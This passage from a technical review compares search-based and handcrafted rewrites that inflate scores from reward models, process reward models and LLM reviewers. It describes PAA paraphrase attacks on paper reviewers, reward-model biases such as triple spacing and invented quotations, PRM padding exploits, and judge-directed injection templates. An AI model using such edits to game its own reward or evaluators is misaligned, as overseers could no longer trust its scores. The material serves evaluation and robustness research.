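| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

The contrast between the scorers fits the theory but doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues didn't measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$ and inferred the maximum useful widths from the results. The PRM searches never reached a width beyond which accuracy kept falling, and width 4 took about a week of computing per subject and run. The drops in accuracy under perplexity scoring are only about 1.2 to 1.5 times their standard errors. If they are real, independent errors can't explain them, and a likelier reason is that perplexity sometimes gives wrong steps better scores than correct ones.

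On high-school biology questions, Mistral with perplexity scoring answered 63.0% correctly with a beam width of 1 and 59.7% with a width of 4. Dalal and colleagues examined 25 questions that only the narrower search got right. The wrong answers from the wider search consistently had higher scores than the right ones, in one case −2.84 against −6.71. In 44% of all selections, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1, so the choice between them was close to random.

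The error that a wider search selects for hurts Dalal and colleagues, who want correct answers, but helps someone who only wants a higher score. On those biology questions, the wider search raised scores even though it failed to find correct answers. A large $\sigma$ reduces the maximum useful width for finding correct answers but increases the score gain at every width. A score-raising search has no maximum useful width, because the expected maximum error keeps growing with $n$, however slowly.

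*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), an earlier study that also used a PRM, found a similar pattern. It compared beam search with a width of 4 to best-of-$n$ selection at equal budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations. On the easier problems, beam search showed signs of overoptimization as the budget grew, while best-of-$n$ did not. The paper attributes this to beam search amplifying spurious features that the PRM had learned. Beam search helped on harder problems, where the language model rarely finds the right answer unaided.

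Depth amplifies scorer errors too. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which a scorer guides a language model as it writes a text of $H$ tokens. The scorer is perfect except that it overrates every partial text ending in one token by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. The distance between the resulting distribution of texts and the intended one grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ until it is near its maximum. With an overrating of 10%, it gets that large within on the order of 100 tokens. A beam search over rewrites also applies the same scorer in every round, so it can keep adding a feature the scorer overrates for as long as a rewrite operator can supply it.

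### Width and branching in BeamAttack

The most detailed measurements of width come from text classifiers. Fazla and colleagues tuned the Zurich version of BeamAttack separately for each task and classifier, using between 10 and 50 texts each time. They tried beam widths from 10 to 100 and stopped widening when the improvement became negligible. These are the widths they chose, each followed by the branching factor:

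| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Hardened RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 25 / 50 | 60 / 80 | 60 / 80 |
| Fact checking | 10 / 30 | 10 / 30 | 60 / 80 |
| Rumours | 10 / 30 | 10 / 10 | 20 / 40 |
| News | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 10 / 10 |
| COVID-19 posts | 15 / 30 | 10 / 30 | 40 / 60 |

The team used the widest or joint widest search against the hardened RoBERTa on every task except news, possibly because news articles are long and computing power was limited. The large settings weren't always necessary. On fact checking, a trial against RoBERTa with a width of 10 and a branching factor of 20 changed the label every time, using 112 queries per text. The final version, with settings of 60 and 80, also changed it every time but used 499 queries per text.

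Fazla and colleagues also varied the width on 30 propaganda texts with RoBERTa as the target, always setting the branching factor equal to the width. The combined score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both changing the label and staying close to the original:

| Width and branching factor | Success rate | BLEURT similarity | Combined score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 531 |
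| 20 | 100% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 1,334 |
| 40 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 3,657 |
| 60 | 100% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 7,152 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 16,500 |

Each doubling of the number of queries raised the combined score by about 0.02, the kind of diminishing return that the extreme-value argument predicts. But at beam widths of 20 and above, every attack succeeded, so the extra queries only produced rewrites closer to the original. A search for a higher reward would use them to keep raising the reward.

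Fazla and colleagues attribute incoherent substitutions to the large beam width. Their measurements don't support this very well, since similarity as scored by BLEURT rose slightly with width. BLEURT may have missed the damage that human readers found, but nearly all the rewrites those readers rated came from searches with settings of 60 and 80, so there is no human comparison between widths.

The branching factor seems a more likely cause. With a branching factor of 80, the search tries the 80 words that the language model ranks as most likely in each gap, and the lowest-ranked of these may fit badly. A wide beam with a branching factor of 10 would avoid most of the bad words, but the sweep changed beam width and branching factor together. When Fazla and colleagues fixed the width at 40 and raised the branching factor from 30 to 70, BLEURT similarity again rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.61,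 so the automatic measure does not support this explanation either.

How a search uses its beam can matter more than the beam's width. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021) reports that its improved algorithm with a width of 1 fooled a BERT classifier more often than ordinary beam search with a width of 6, on two datasets. The improved algorithm gained almost nothing from widths above 2.

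### Thirty-two rounds of paraphrasing

The fullest evidence on long searches concerns LLM judges that review research papers. PAA, the method in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, rewrites only a paper's abstract. A language model first writes eight paraphrases. PAA discards any with a BERTScore similarity to the original below 0.85 or a perplexity more than 1.2 times the original's. It inserts each remaining paraphrase into the paper, recompiles the PDF and has the LLM judge score the paper.

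In each of 32 further steps, the language model is given the earlier paraphrases with their scores and writes eight new ones intended to score higher. The reviewer grades each new paraphrase eight times, and PAA uses the average. PAA then returns the highest-scoring paraphrase from any step. The 32 steps take up to $32 \times 8 \times 8 = 2{,}048$ reviewer calls per paper, with eight fewer for each paraphrase that the filter rejects. The first set of paraphrases adds a few more calls.

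Depth means something different in PAA than in beam search, because each PAA paraphrase starts again from the original abstract, so 32 steps are 32 rounds of feedback rather than 32 edits on top of one another. This limits drift in meaning, but PAA can build up combinations of changes only if the language model identifies what the best paraphrases have in common. In the paper's pseudocode, PAA shows the model the eight best paraphrases so far, much as a beam search with a width of 8 would keep them. According to the main text, it shows the eight from the previous step instead.

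The experiments covered 128 papers in the format of each of five conferences, none of which had been accepted there. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4. These three also served as attackers, along with OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. The table shows average scores for four of the conferences, with ranges across the attacking models:

| Conference | Scale | Original | Unguided paraphrases | PAA, attacker sees only the abstract | PAA, attacker sees the full paper |
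|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 1–6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9–4.5 | 4.4–4.8 |
| ICML | 1–5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0–3.6 | 3.2–3.7 |
| ICLR | 0–10 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2–6.0 | 6.2–6.4 |
| AAAI | 1–8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4–5.4 | 5.3–5.7 |

On the fifth, ACL, PAA raised the average from 2.1 to between 2.8 and 3.8 on a 5-point scale.

The last two columns of the table reverse the paper's labels, which are almost certainly swapped. The paper labels the first score in each pair "full paper" and the second "abstract only". By those labels, seeing the full paper weakened the attack in all 15 comparisons, but the paper's text concludes that it strengthened the attack. OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 also have scores labeled "full paper", even though they couldn't read PDFs and saw only the abstract. With the labels reversed, seeing the full paper added between 0.1 and 0.8 points, and 0.3 on average.

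The unguided baseline generated as many paraphrases as PAA but didn't show the language model any scores. It gained only 0.2 to 0.5 points in the four conferences above, compared with 0.6 to 2.7 for PAA. The paper doesn't explain how the baseline chose its final paraphrase, which affects how to interpret this gap. If it took the highest-scoring of its 256 paraphrases, feedback matters far more than the number of attempts. If it took a typical one, PAA's advantage reflects both feedback and choosing the best of 256.

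In the first case, the baseline's gain might not come from wording at all. The expected maximum of 256 independent errors is about 2.8 standard deviations. Averaging eight reviews divides the standard deviation of the error by $\sqrt 8$, which is also about 2.8. The best of 256 averages should therefore be about one single-review standard deviation above the true mean, even if the abstract never changes. A reviewer whose grades for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points would produce the baseline's entire gain.

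The choice of papers may also have contributed to PAA's gains, because the experiment included only papers that the LLM reviewers had scored below half the maximum. But random variation in the target's reviews can't explain all of the gains, because PAA's paraphrases also raised scores from reviewers that the search hadn't used.

The paper plots the gain over the 32 steps and describes a consistent upward trend for all five attackers. The best score so far can never go down, so a rise alone isn't evidence of learning. But independent random attempts should reach half their final gain in the first step and more than 80% by the eighth, so a steady rise through all 32 steps would be hard to get without useful feedback.

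The tuning tried 4, 8 or 16 paraphrases per step, 4, 8 or 16 reviews per paraphrase, and 16, 32 or 64 steps. The middle value won each time, but the appendix on tuning doesn't give the scores of the alternatives. If a search returns its best result, its search score can't be lower after 64 steps than after 32, so 32 must have been chosen to save compute, because of a tie, or on some other measure. The largest combination would have used 16,384 calls per paper, eight times as many as the chosen one.

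Selecting paraphrases by score didn't noticeably damage their meaning. Three doctoral students rated 64 abstracts from 0 (completely different meaning) to 2 (exactly the same). On average, PAA's paraphrases scored 1.73 and simple paraphrases 1.67, a difference that was not statistically significant. PAIR, which has no constraint on meaning, scored 0.57. The ratings for natural language were 1.70 for PAA, 1.63 for simple paraphrases and 1.47 for PAIR. PAA preserved meaning much better than BeamAttack, but an average of 1.73 still means that the raters saw some change in meaning 13% to 27% of the time, and even a small change can make an abstract's claims stronger.

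### Width against depth at equal budgets

No published experiment appears to vary width and depth at a fixed query budget for meaning-preserving rewrites and a preference reward model. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It has a language model revise its answers using a preference reward model's scores. In each round, the language model compares the highest- and lowest-scoring answers so far, writes a critique, and uses it to produce a new set. The revisions can add facts and examples, so they don't preserve meaning.

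Searches with two rounds of 15 answers, three rounds of 10 and four rounds of 5 reached similar reward scores. Including the initial set of answers, these searches scored 45, 40 and 25 answers respectively, so the deepest search used little more than half as many queries as the widest. The first round of revision improved scores the most, and widening the search from 5 answers to 20 helped before the gains levelled off.

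The paper also compares two rounds of 5, which produce 15 answers in total, with best-of-$n$ selection. The revised answers won 65% of comparisons against the best of 30 and 58% against the best of 60. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so they measure its preferences rather than the gain in reward. More rounds also help only if the rewriter is capable. When Llama-3.1-8B did the revising, reward scores fell from round to round.

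Li, Qian and Mou compare strategies at an equal budget with a preference reward model, but they generate answers from scratch and vary how the search divides its queries. Their method writes several 100-token openings, samples some completions of each, and uses the rest of the budget to complete the most promising one. With 300 answers per problem, the best split was three openings with 40 trial completions each, followed by 180 more completions of the chosen opening. The average reward was about 0.75 points higher per problem than with best-of-300. Choosing the opening with the highest predicted maximum also worked much better than choosing the one with the highest average. A beam search over rewrites could similarly keep the texts whose rewrites vary most in score, even if their own scores are a little lower.

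*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) varied breadth and depth at a fixed total budget, though on mathematical problems such as packing circles rather than on reward models. A language model proposed eight, four or two candidates per step, and took more steps when it proposed fewer. No split was best in every case. Deeper refinement mainly helped when the chosen line of search was already promising, and it could put too many steps into a weak one.

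Comparisons at "equal compute" don't always use equal numbers of queries. Yu and colleagues report that their tree search scored 84.2 on a grammar classifier, while best-of-4 scored 63.6 with the same number of language model evaluations per step. They don't count calls to the scorer. With a beam width of 4, a branching factor of 5 and 128 steps, their search makes about 2,500 calls, while best-of-4 makes four. The comparison is therefore far from equal for a searcher with black-box access, because every call counts against the query budget.

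## Does search find more than edits written by hand?

A handcrafted edit is a transformation that someone fixes in advance and applies without looking at the scores. For example, a person who suspects that bold type raises a reward model's scores can put the key phrases of every answer in bold. A search can take hundreds of queries per text, so it is worth running only if it raises the score by clearly more than a handcrafted edit does.

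### What a fair comparison needs

Search and hand editing have to be compared using the same starting texts, scorer and semantic filter, since a looser filter alone can determine which method does better.

Query counts are harder to equalise, because someone with a list of $k$ handcrafted edits can use it in several ways. Applying one favourite edit to every text takes no queries. Testing all $k$ on a sample of texts, then applying the edit with the highest average gain to every text, takes queries only for the sample. Trying all $k$ on every text and keeping the best version takes $k+1$ queries per text. This last method is a small search, and it's the right baseline for a beam search because both return the highest-scoring version they find of each text.

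Comparing a search with the average handcrafted edit makes almost any search look good. In the earlier example of operators with independent gains, the average operator gains nothing, but the best of 28 would gain about 1.0. A search that gained 0.9 would therefore do worse than trying all 28.

If the search has 161 queries and the list has only 28 edits, the remaining queries should go to random combinations of those edits. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the benefit of searching from the benefit of more tries. If the scorer is an LLM judge whose grades vary between runs, it should also regrade both winning texts, because the method with more tries has more chances of a lucky grade.

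### Handcrafted edits and preference reward models

Wu and colleagues tested one of the longest lists of handcrafted edits, the 28 transformations in reWordBench. They applied them to pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a standard test set, and measured how much less often each reward model preferred the better response. Seven of the ten models return a numerical score, and the other three are language models that pick one of two responses. The table gives the smallest and largest falls in accuracy among the ten models for some of the edits, with negative numbers for rises:

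| Edit | Text it changes | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment "# bad" on each line of the better program, "# good" on the worse one | responses | 35 to 86 |
| Append each program to the end of the other | responses | 17 to 78 |
| Role-play instructions to be amoral and never refuse | prompt | −8 to 82 |
| Encode the prompt by shifting each letter two places | prompt | 7 to 73 |
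| Quote the better response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | prompt | 3 to 43 |
| Exchange the answer formats of two mathematical solutions | responses | −1 to 23 |
| Comment "# bad" on every line of both programs | responses | −22 to 20 |
| Shorten variable names and remove spaces in code | responses | −3 to 18 |
| Add quotation marks around everything | both | −4 to 2 |

Most of the largest falls in accuracy come from edits that a search over faithful rewrites couldn't or shouldn't make. For example, labelling the better program "bad" and the worse one "good" requires knowing which is better. This edit reduced one model's accuracy from 96% to 10%, while adding the comment "# bad" to both programs reduced it only to 90%.

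Appending the other program doesn't change what either program does, because each one returns its result before the appended code could run. This edit cut a Skywork model's accuracy from 93% to 15%. But to use it on a wrong program, a person needs a correct program to append, and could submit that instead.

Of the 28 transformations, eight change only the prompt, 15 change both the prompt and the responses, and five change only the responses. Only those five fit the search problem, because its prompt is fixed. Among them, swapping the answer formats comes closest to a faithful rewrite. Wu and colleagues found that this swap considerably raised the raw scores of wrong solutions and lowered those of correct ones. Putting a wrong answer in a box is therefore a handcrafted edit that raises a preference reward model's score without changing what the text claims.

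No single edit was the most damaging for every reward model. The "good" and "bad" comments did the most harm to five models, and appending the other program did the most harm to three. The letter-shifting code was worst for one model and the role-play instructions for another. Some edits helped. Adding a string of empty phrases such as "and true is true" raised one model's accuracy from 71% to 83%. Someone who relies on a single edit could easily choose one that has no effect on their model, or the opposite of the effect they want.

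Wu and colleagues designed all 28 transformations without reference to any particular reward model. They expect edits learned for a specific model to do more damage, but they didn't test this.

### Handcrafted edits and process reward models

The evidence on PRMs is closer to the question, because Shihab and colleagues changed only the reasoning chain and measured the scores directly. Llama-3-70B wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and then inserted an error in half of the chains. Shihab and colleagues removed unusable chains and applied three fixed edits to the remaining 4,687.

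They report the inflation rate, with the threshold of a tenth, and the correlation loss, which is the fall in the correlation between the PRM's score and whether the final answer is correct. If an edit raised the score of every chain by the same amount, the inflation rate could be high with no correlation loss at all. A developer who applied the edit to every chain would then lose nothing, but someone who applied it only to their own chain would gain an advantage. Each cell below gives the inflation rate and then the correlation loss:

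| PRM | Correlation before | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confidence markers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 22.4% / 0.128 | 32.8% / 0.152 | 6.5% / 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 47.6% / 0.089 | 21.5% / 0.035 | 13.9% / 0.015 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 11.8% / 0.048 | 30.2% / 0.115 | 9.5% / 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 38.8% / 0.093 | 15.1% / 0.049 | 8.1% / 0.010 |
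| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | 1.9% / −0.059 | 1.4% / −0.014 | 2.8% / 0.002 |

RLHFlow-PRM looks robust, but its scores had little correlation with correctness even before the edits. Length alone does not explain the loss from restatements, since adding neutral filler reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, about a tenth as much. When Llama-3-8B, a general language model, was prompted to judge the same chains, its correlation fell by at most 0.014 under any edit.

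Shihab and colleagues explain the effect of reordering as random noise. If an edit adds noise that is unrelated to both correctness and the original score, a correlation of $\rho$ shrinks to

$$\rho' = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}},$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the original scores and $\sigma_\eta$ that of the noise. Math-Shepherd's correlation fell from 0.381 to 0.229, which would require noise with a standard deviation about 1.3 times that of the scores themselves. But their plot of the score distributions points to a different explanation. After reordering, the chains with planted errors moved towards higher scores, while the correct chains mostly stayed where they were. Noise unrelated to correctness would have affected both groups alike. Reordering seems to have helped the wrong chains in particular, which is worse for anyone who uses the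 PRM to tell them apart.

The best single edit to use on all five PRMs was restatement, which inflated 24.5% of chains on average. Choosing the best edit from the short list for each PRM raises the average to 30.4%, and a small sample of chains would be enough to make that choice.

Choosing the best edit for each chain would inflate more scores than using the same edit on every chain. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, at least one of the three edits must have inflated the scores of between 48% of chains (if the other two worked only where restatements did) and 83% (if no two edits worked on the same chain). The figure would be 65% if the edits worked independently of one another. A search should have to beat this figure, which takes four queries per chain to reach, rather than the 47.6% that the best single edit achieved.

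Shihab and colleagues deliberately kept their edits simple, and they note that an attacker who adapted the edits to the scores might find more weaknesses. They also didn't test combinations of the three edits.

### A search that did no better than trying everything

Shihab and Afrin ran a search on PRMs with MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm. Such algorithms look for many different kinds of good solutions instead of a single best one.

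Their search uses five kinds of edit, such as adding steps that only appear to check the answer, at five strengths each, which makes a grid of 25 cells. The search starts with one edit of each kind. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, changes either the kind of edit or its strength, applies the new edit to the original solution and scores the result. The new version goes in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a version with a smaller gain in score.

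Beam search keeps the highest-scoring texts even if they are all variations on one trick, while MAP-Elites keeps the best version in each cell, even if versions in other cells score much higher. Unlike beam search, the search here never builds up a sequence of edits, because every candidate is a single edit of the original solution.

These edits are not meant to preserve meaning. Shihab and Afrin counted an edit as an exploit only if it both raised the score and turned a correct final answer into a wrong one, so an exact answer check would reject every exploit they found. The experiment is useful for comparing search methods, but it doesn't measure how far a faithful rewrite can raise a PRM's score.

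The main target was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The search tried 45 candidates for each of 107 correct solutions to school mathematics problems, or 4,815 in total. When the PRM's step scores were averaged, the search found 44 exploits, from about 17% of the problems. The largest gain was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the lowest step score was used instead, the search found only one exploit. This is consistent with padding, since extra steps can raise a mean but not a minimum.

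The contrast was weaker on harder problems from the MATH-500 set, where the search found 41 exploits with the mean and 19 with the minimum. On these problems, the minimum mainly limited the size of the exploits, with a largest gain of 0.020 compared with 0.232 for the mean. The number of exploits can also overstate their effect. With a PRM from RLHFlow, the search found 645 exploits under the mean, but none gained more than 0.005.

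Shihab and Afrin then gave other methods the same budget of 45 candidates per problem. One picked edits at random, one worked through the whole grid, and one pursued only the largest gain. They report two comparisons, the second on 54 of the problems:

| Method | Cells with an exploit, first comparison | Cells with an exploit, second comparison | Average best gain per problem, second comparison |
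|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 40% | 40% | 0.021 |
| Random edits | 48% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Whole grid | 48% | 48% | 0.024 |
| Largest gain only | 12% | 18% | 0.009 |

MAP-Elites never came first, because a budget of 45 queries is enough to try all 25 cells with 20 queries left over. Choosing carefully which cell to try next then adds nothing, and it can waste queries on cells already visited. Shihab and Afrin make the same point, and they value the grid as a record of which kinds of edit work, not as a better way to find them.

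The search that pursued only the largest gain did much worse than picking at random, even at finding large gains. On most problems nearly every edit gains nothing, so the search probably had no small gains to follow toward larger ones. A greedy search over rewrites could fail in the same way if most single edits leave the score unchanged or lower it.

A further test suggests that finding this weakness didn't require a search. Shihab and Afrin replaced the deceptive edits with five plain ones, all of which changed the final number. Three corrupted the working, and two added contentless filler or restated the goal. All 47 exploits came from those two, which someone who knew that the system averages the step scores could have written by hand.

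### Searching for descriptions of biases

In the opposite situation, nobody knows what to put on the list. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* searches for plain-language descriptions of features that a preference reward model wrongly favours, such as "triple spaces between words". Each description then works as a rewrite operator for any text.

A language model first reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that seem to go with high scores. To test a feature $A$, another language model rewrites each response twice, once with the feature and once without it, and changes as little else as possible. The strength of the bias is the average difference in score,

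$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with } A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without } A})\big].$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also compares the two versions, as a stand-in for human judgement. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model scores the version with it higher and Claude usually prefers the one without it. The search keeps the descriptions that do best on these two measures together, uses a language model to write variations on them, and repeats.

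The target was Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, and the search covered 20 topics. It produced 17 candidate biases in seven of them, and ten held up statistically on new prompts for both the reward model and Claude. Triple spacing was the most surprising. Its history shows how a search can reach an edit that few people would think of:

| Round | Feature | Average change in score | How often Claude preferred the version with the feature |
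|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The line began by accident, with a typing error in one of the sampled responses. Typing errors and doubled words lowered the score, so a search that ranked candidates by score alone would probably have dropped them before it reached spacing. They survived because Claude judged them to be so bad, which counted in their favour on the second measure. A beam search for high scores has no second measure, so it would need a wide beam or some other source of variety to follow the same path.

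Known biases still provided some of the largest gains. As a check, the study measured seven style and format features that earlier research had listed by hand. On a broad mix of prompts, only bold type clearly raised the score (by 0.39), while emojis lowered it by 2.20. But on requests for how-to guides, lists raised the score by 2.30 and bold type by 1.04. Lists had several times the effect of triple spacing, although the figures come from different topics. An edit written by hand can therefore be useless on average but very effective for one kind of prompt.

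The search also showed that the reward model gave higher scores to answers about events that never happened when they included invented quotations from officials. The researchers then wrote a broader edit by hand that added specific false details, and it raised the score by 2.52 on average. A semantic filter should reject this edit, but the example shows that a person can use a weakness found by search to write a stronger edit.

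Using the same total number of candidates, the study also compared repeated refinement with flat sampling, in which the language model proposes all the descriptions at once. Five rounds with four variations per description worked best, followed by three rounds with eight variations, then flat sampling. The researchers treat this ranking as provisional because they ran each version only once and only six topics produced any biases that passed the final tests.

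Refinement plausibly helps because it can vary one feature to reach a related one that none of the sampled responses contain. The first step can't propose such features, and ordinary responses rarely have triple spaces, for example. In a separate test, the researchers planted artificial biases in a reward model and checked whether the first step proposed them. It did so most reliably when a fair share of the responses had the feature and a fair share lacked it.

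### Direct comparisons on other scorers

*JevAdvBench* compares a single attempt with a full search on the same texts. Its target, Jev, is a decision model that returns a probability, an option or a level instead of a reward. An attack succeeds if it turns a correct decision into a wrong one. A language model's first proposal succeeded in 13.1% of 465 cases, and the full search succeeded in 43.2%. The same review of both sets removed edits that had changed the correct answer. Resending the same request unedited gave a wrong decision 0.17% of the time.

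The first proposal is a fair substitute for a handcrafted edit, because the language model wrote it from a fixed recipe without any feedback from Jev. 29.0% of attacks succeeded within 24 queries, or roughly one round of search. About half of the search's advantage therefore came from having about 24 tries. The rest came from later rounds, which had both more tries and more feedback, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

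More tries helped much less than they would if every case were equally easy to attack. If each of 24 independent tries had a 13.1% chance of success, 97% of attacks would succeed in the first round. Only 29% did, which means that some cases are easy to attack and that almost nothing the language model proposes works on many others.

For a search over faithful rewrites, the results for each kind of edit matter more than the total. When the first proposal only reworded the text, it succeeded 0.8% of the time. Across the whole benchmark, full searches succeeded with 8.0% of sentence paraphrases, 9.1% of synonym substitutions and 24.1% of character edits, and the successful character edits took a median of 578 queries. Search therefore made a large relative difference to rewording, but from a very low base. Inserting a fallacious argument for the wrong answer succeeded 77.2% of the time. These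 insertions passed the review because they leave the correct answer unchanged, but a two-way entailment test should reject them as added claims.

Handcrafted edits did better than search in a comparison on LLM judges. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fixed attacks and seven that optimise the text, each with a limited budget. A fixed combination of templates came first against all four judges. It succeeded 94.55% of the time when the judge graded one answer and 51.06% when the judge compared two.

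For single answers, Li and colleagues compute these rates by subtracting the change in the text's measured quality from the change in its grade and counting any positive result as a success. An attack therefore succeeds if it makes the text worse and leaves the grade unchanged. This favours crude templates, which add irrelevant material to the answer. The templates also plant instructions or fake reasoning for the judge to follow, so they are not meaning-preserving rewrites. Several of the optimised attacks had been tuned on a different model and transferred poorly.

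The ranking was different for a commercial judge from Alibaba. The standard attacks had little effect on it, but optimised text combined with a long suffix raised its scores substantially. A fixed template works as long as the target has the weakness it was designed to exploit. If the developers have already fixed that weakness, an attacker has to look for another one.

An AI agent can also write a better list of tests without any search over scores. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) had an agent read a description of each LLM judge, its implementation and some sample texts, then write tests for that judge. Across judges for five qualities, such as faithfulness and toxicity, the agent produced 108 different test recipes that fitted the judge's purpose, compared with seven from an existing test suite whose recipes people had written in advance. The agent's tests exposed faults in all five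 judges, while the existing suite found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity.

The agent's suite also had 3.7 times as many validated groups of tests, so part of its advantage may come from testing more. But Ludwick and Hsiao give a good reason why a fixed list falls short. Adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage, so no general rule about verbosity can suit both. Likewise, formatting shouldn't affect a score for faithfulness but may well affect one for professionalism.

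### When a search is worth its queries

Search saves more queries when there are more possible combinations of edits. If each edit can apply only once and order doesn't matter, eight edits give 93 texts with at most three edits, counting the original. A beam search with a width of 5 and a depth of 3 takes up to 74 queries, so it saves little compared with trying all 93, and it may miss the best one. With 28 edits there are 3,683 such texts, and the same beam search needs at most 294 queries. The possible free paraphrases by a language model can't all be listed, so search or sampling is the only option.

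For search to help, the edits also have to interact. If their gains add up, a person can score the original and each of eight edits alone, apply all the edits that helped, and score the result, which takes ten queries. The semantic filter may reject the full combination, but testing smaller combinations against the filter uses no queries. Search is useful when an edit helps only when combined with another, as in the worked example, where C lowered the score alone but raised it after B. None of the experiments on handcrafted edits above measured how often this happens.

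Even with a good list, learning from the scores may add little: BITE's bandit barely beat a random choice among the same eight edits.

A fixed list also needs far fewer queries when there are many texts. Testing 28 edits on a sample of 100 answers takes 2,900 queries, including the originals, and applying the best edit to further answers takes no more. A beam search has to start again for each answer, so at 294 queries per answer it would need about 2.9 million for 10,000 answers, though it may well raise each answer's score more.

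A list of handwritten edits also gives clearer results. The average gain from adding a heading to 100 answers estimates the effect of that one edit, and its margin of error is easy to calculate. A search returns a different mixture of edits for each text, and selects each mixture partly because errors in the score happen to favor it. Finding out which edit mattered requires undoing the edits one at a time and rescoring the text, and even that can mislead if the edits interact.

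But a list of handwritten edits can only test for weaknesses that someone has already thought of, so a scorer that passes every test may still have others. Search is then most useful for extending the list. Once a search has found that triple spacing raises one reward model's score, anyone can test the same edit on another model with two queries per text, one for the original and one for the edited version.

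## Does a higher score mean a better text?

A higher score sometimes means a better text. Clarity is part of quality, so a search may raise the score by making the text clearer, as a good editor would. In that case, the gain is evidence that the reward model works.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a reward model trained on professional writers' edits. A language model produces several edited versions of a draft, and the reward model ranks them. Professionals who judged the results largely agreed with its scores. But its developers built it specifically to judge writing. On their benchmark of writing quality, leading language models and reward models did little better than chance.

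Whether a higher score from an ordinary reward model means a better text depends on what the rewrite changed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* collected human judgements on 100 pairs of rewrites for each of five features, with three people judging each pair. When a rewrite added list formatting, reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, so a higher score for a list was usually justified. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, found that human preferences correlate with better style, but less strongly than the models' predictions do. A gain from style is therefore likely to be partly deserved and partly excessive, and we can't tell the proportions from the score alone.

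### Readers and answer keys

The most direct test is a blind comparison, in which readers see the original and the searched rewrite in random order and say which is better. If readers prefer the rewrite 60% of the time, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual significance level. The pairs should include only rewrites that the search selected, since those are the most likely to have scored well because of an error in the reward model.

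Readers can be wrong too, so the text they prefer in the test isn't always the one that serves them better. They may miss a false claim in fluent prose, or prefer a confident tone for bad reasons. The reward model may score that tone higher for the same reasons, because it was trained on the preferences of people like them.

The human raters in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* judged whether abstracts rewritten by its method, PAA, kept their meaning and read naturally, but not whether they were better than the originals. The paper also compares LLM reviewers' scores for ICLR submissions with those from the human reviewers. The LLM reviewers scored the original papers 0.4 points lower than the human reviewers did. With the rewritten abstracts, the LLM scores were significantly higher than the human scores for the originals. But the human reviewers never read the rewritten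 abstracts, and they might have scored those versions higher too.

As scores rose, the sentiment of the written LLM reviews hardly changed. This hints that the new abstract did not make the paper's merits clearer, since clearer merits would probably have made the reviews more positive too.

An answer key is more objective, but it only shows whether the final answer is correct. A faithful rewrite keeps the final answer, so checking one rewrite against the key only catches failures of the semantic filter. The key is more useful when the scorer is supposed to measure correctness. If a PRM gives a wrong solution a higher score because of new wording, that is an error, however elegant the wording. The same gain from a preference reward model could be fair, because such a model is supposed to reward clarity too.

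An answer key can also expose errors that several scorers share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained to solve school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average of verdicts from four models, including the model being trained. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising, so the decline could not be detected from the reward alone.

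### A second scorer

An easier test is to score both texts with a scorer that the search never used, which takes two queries per pair. If the gain disappears, the search probably exploited a quirk of the first scorer, although the second may just have missed a real improvement. The result is harder to interpret if the gain remains.

Suppose that the quality of the candidate rewrites has variance $V_q$, and that each scorer adds an error with variance $V_e$ that is unrelated to quality. The two scorers' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. If everything follows a normal distribution and the scorers use the same scale, the expected share of the gain that the second scorer confirms is

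$$\frac{V_q + \rho V_e}{V_q + V_e}.$$

If the errors are unrelated, $\rho = 0$ and this is exactly the share of the gain that is real. But if half the gain survives, that could happen in at least two ways. Quality and error may vary equally, with unrelated errors, in which case half the gain is real. Or quality may not vary at all and the errors may have a correlation of 0.5, in which case none of the gain is real.

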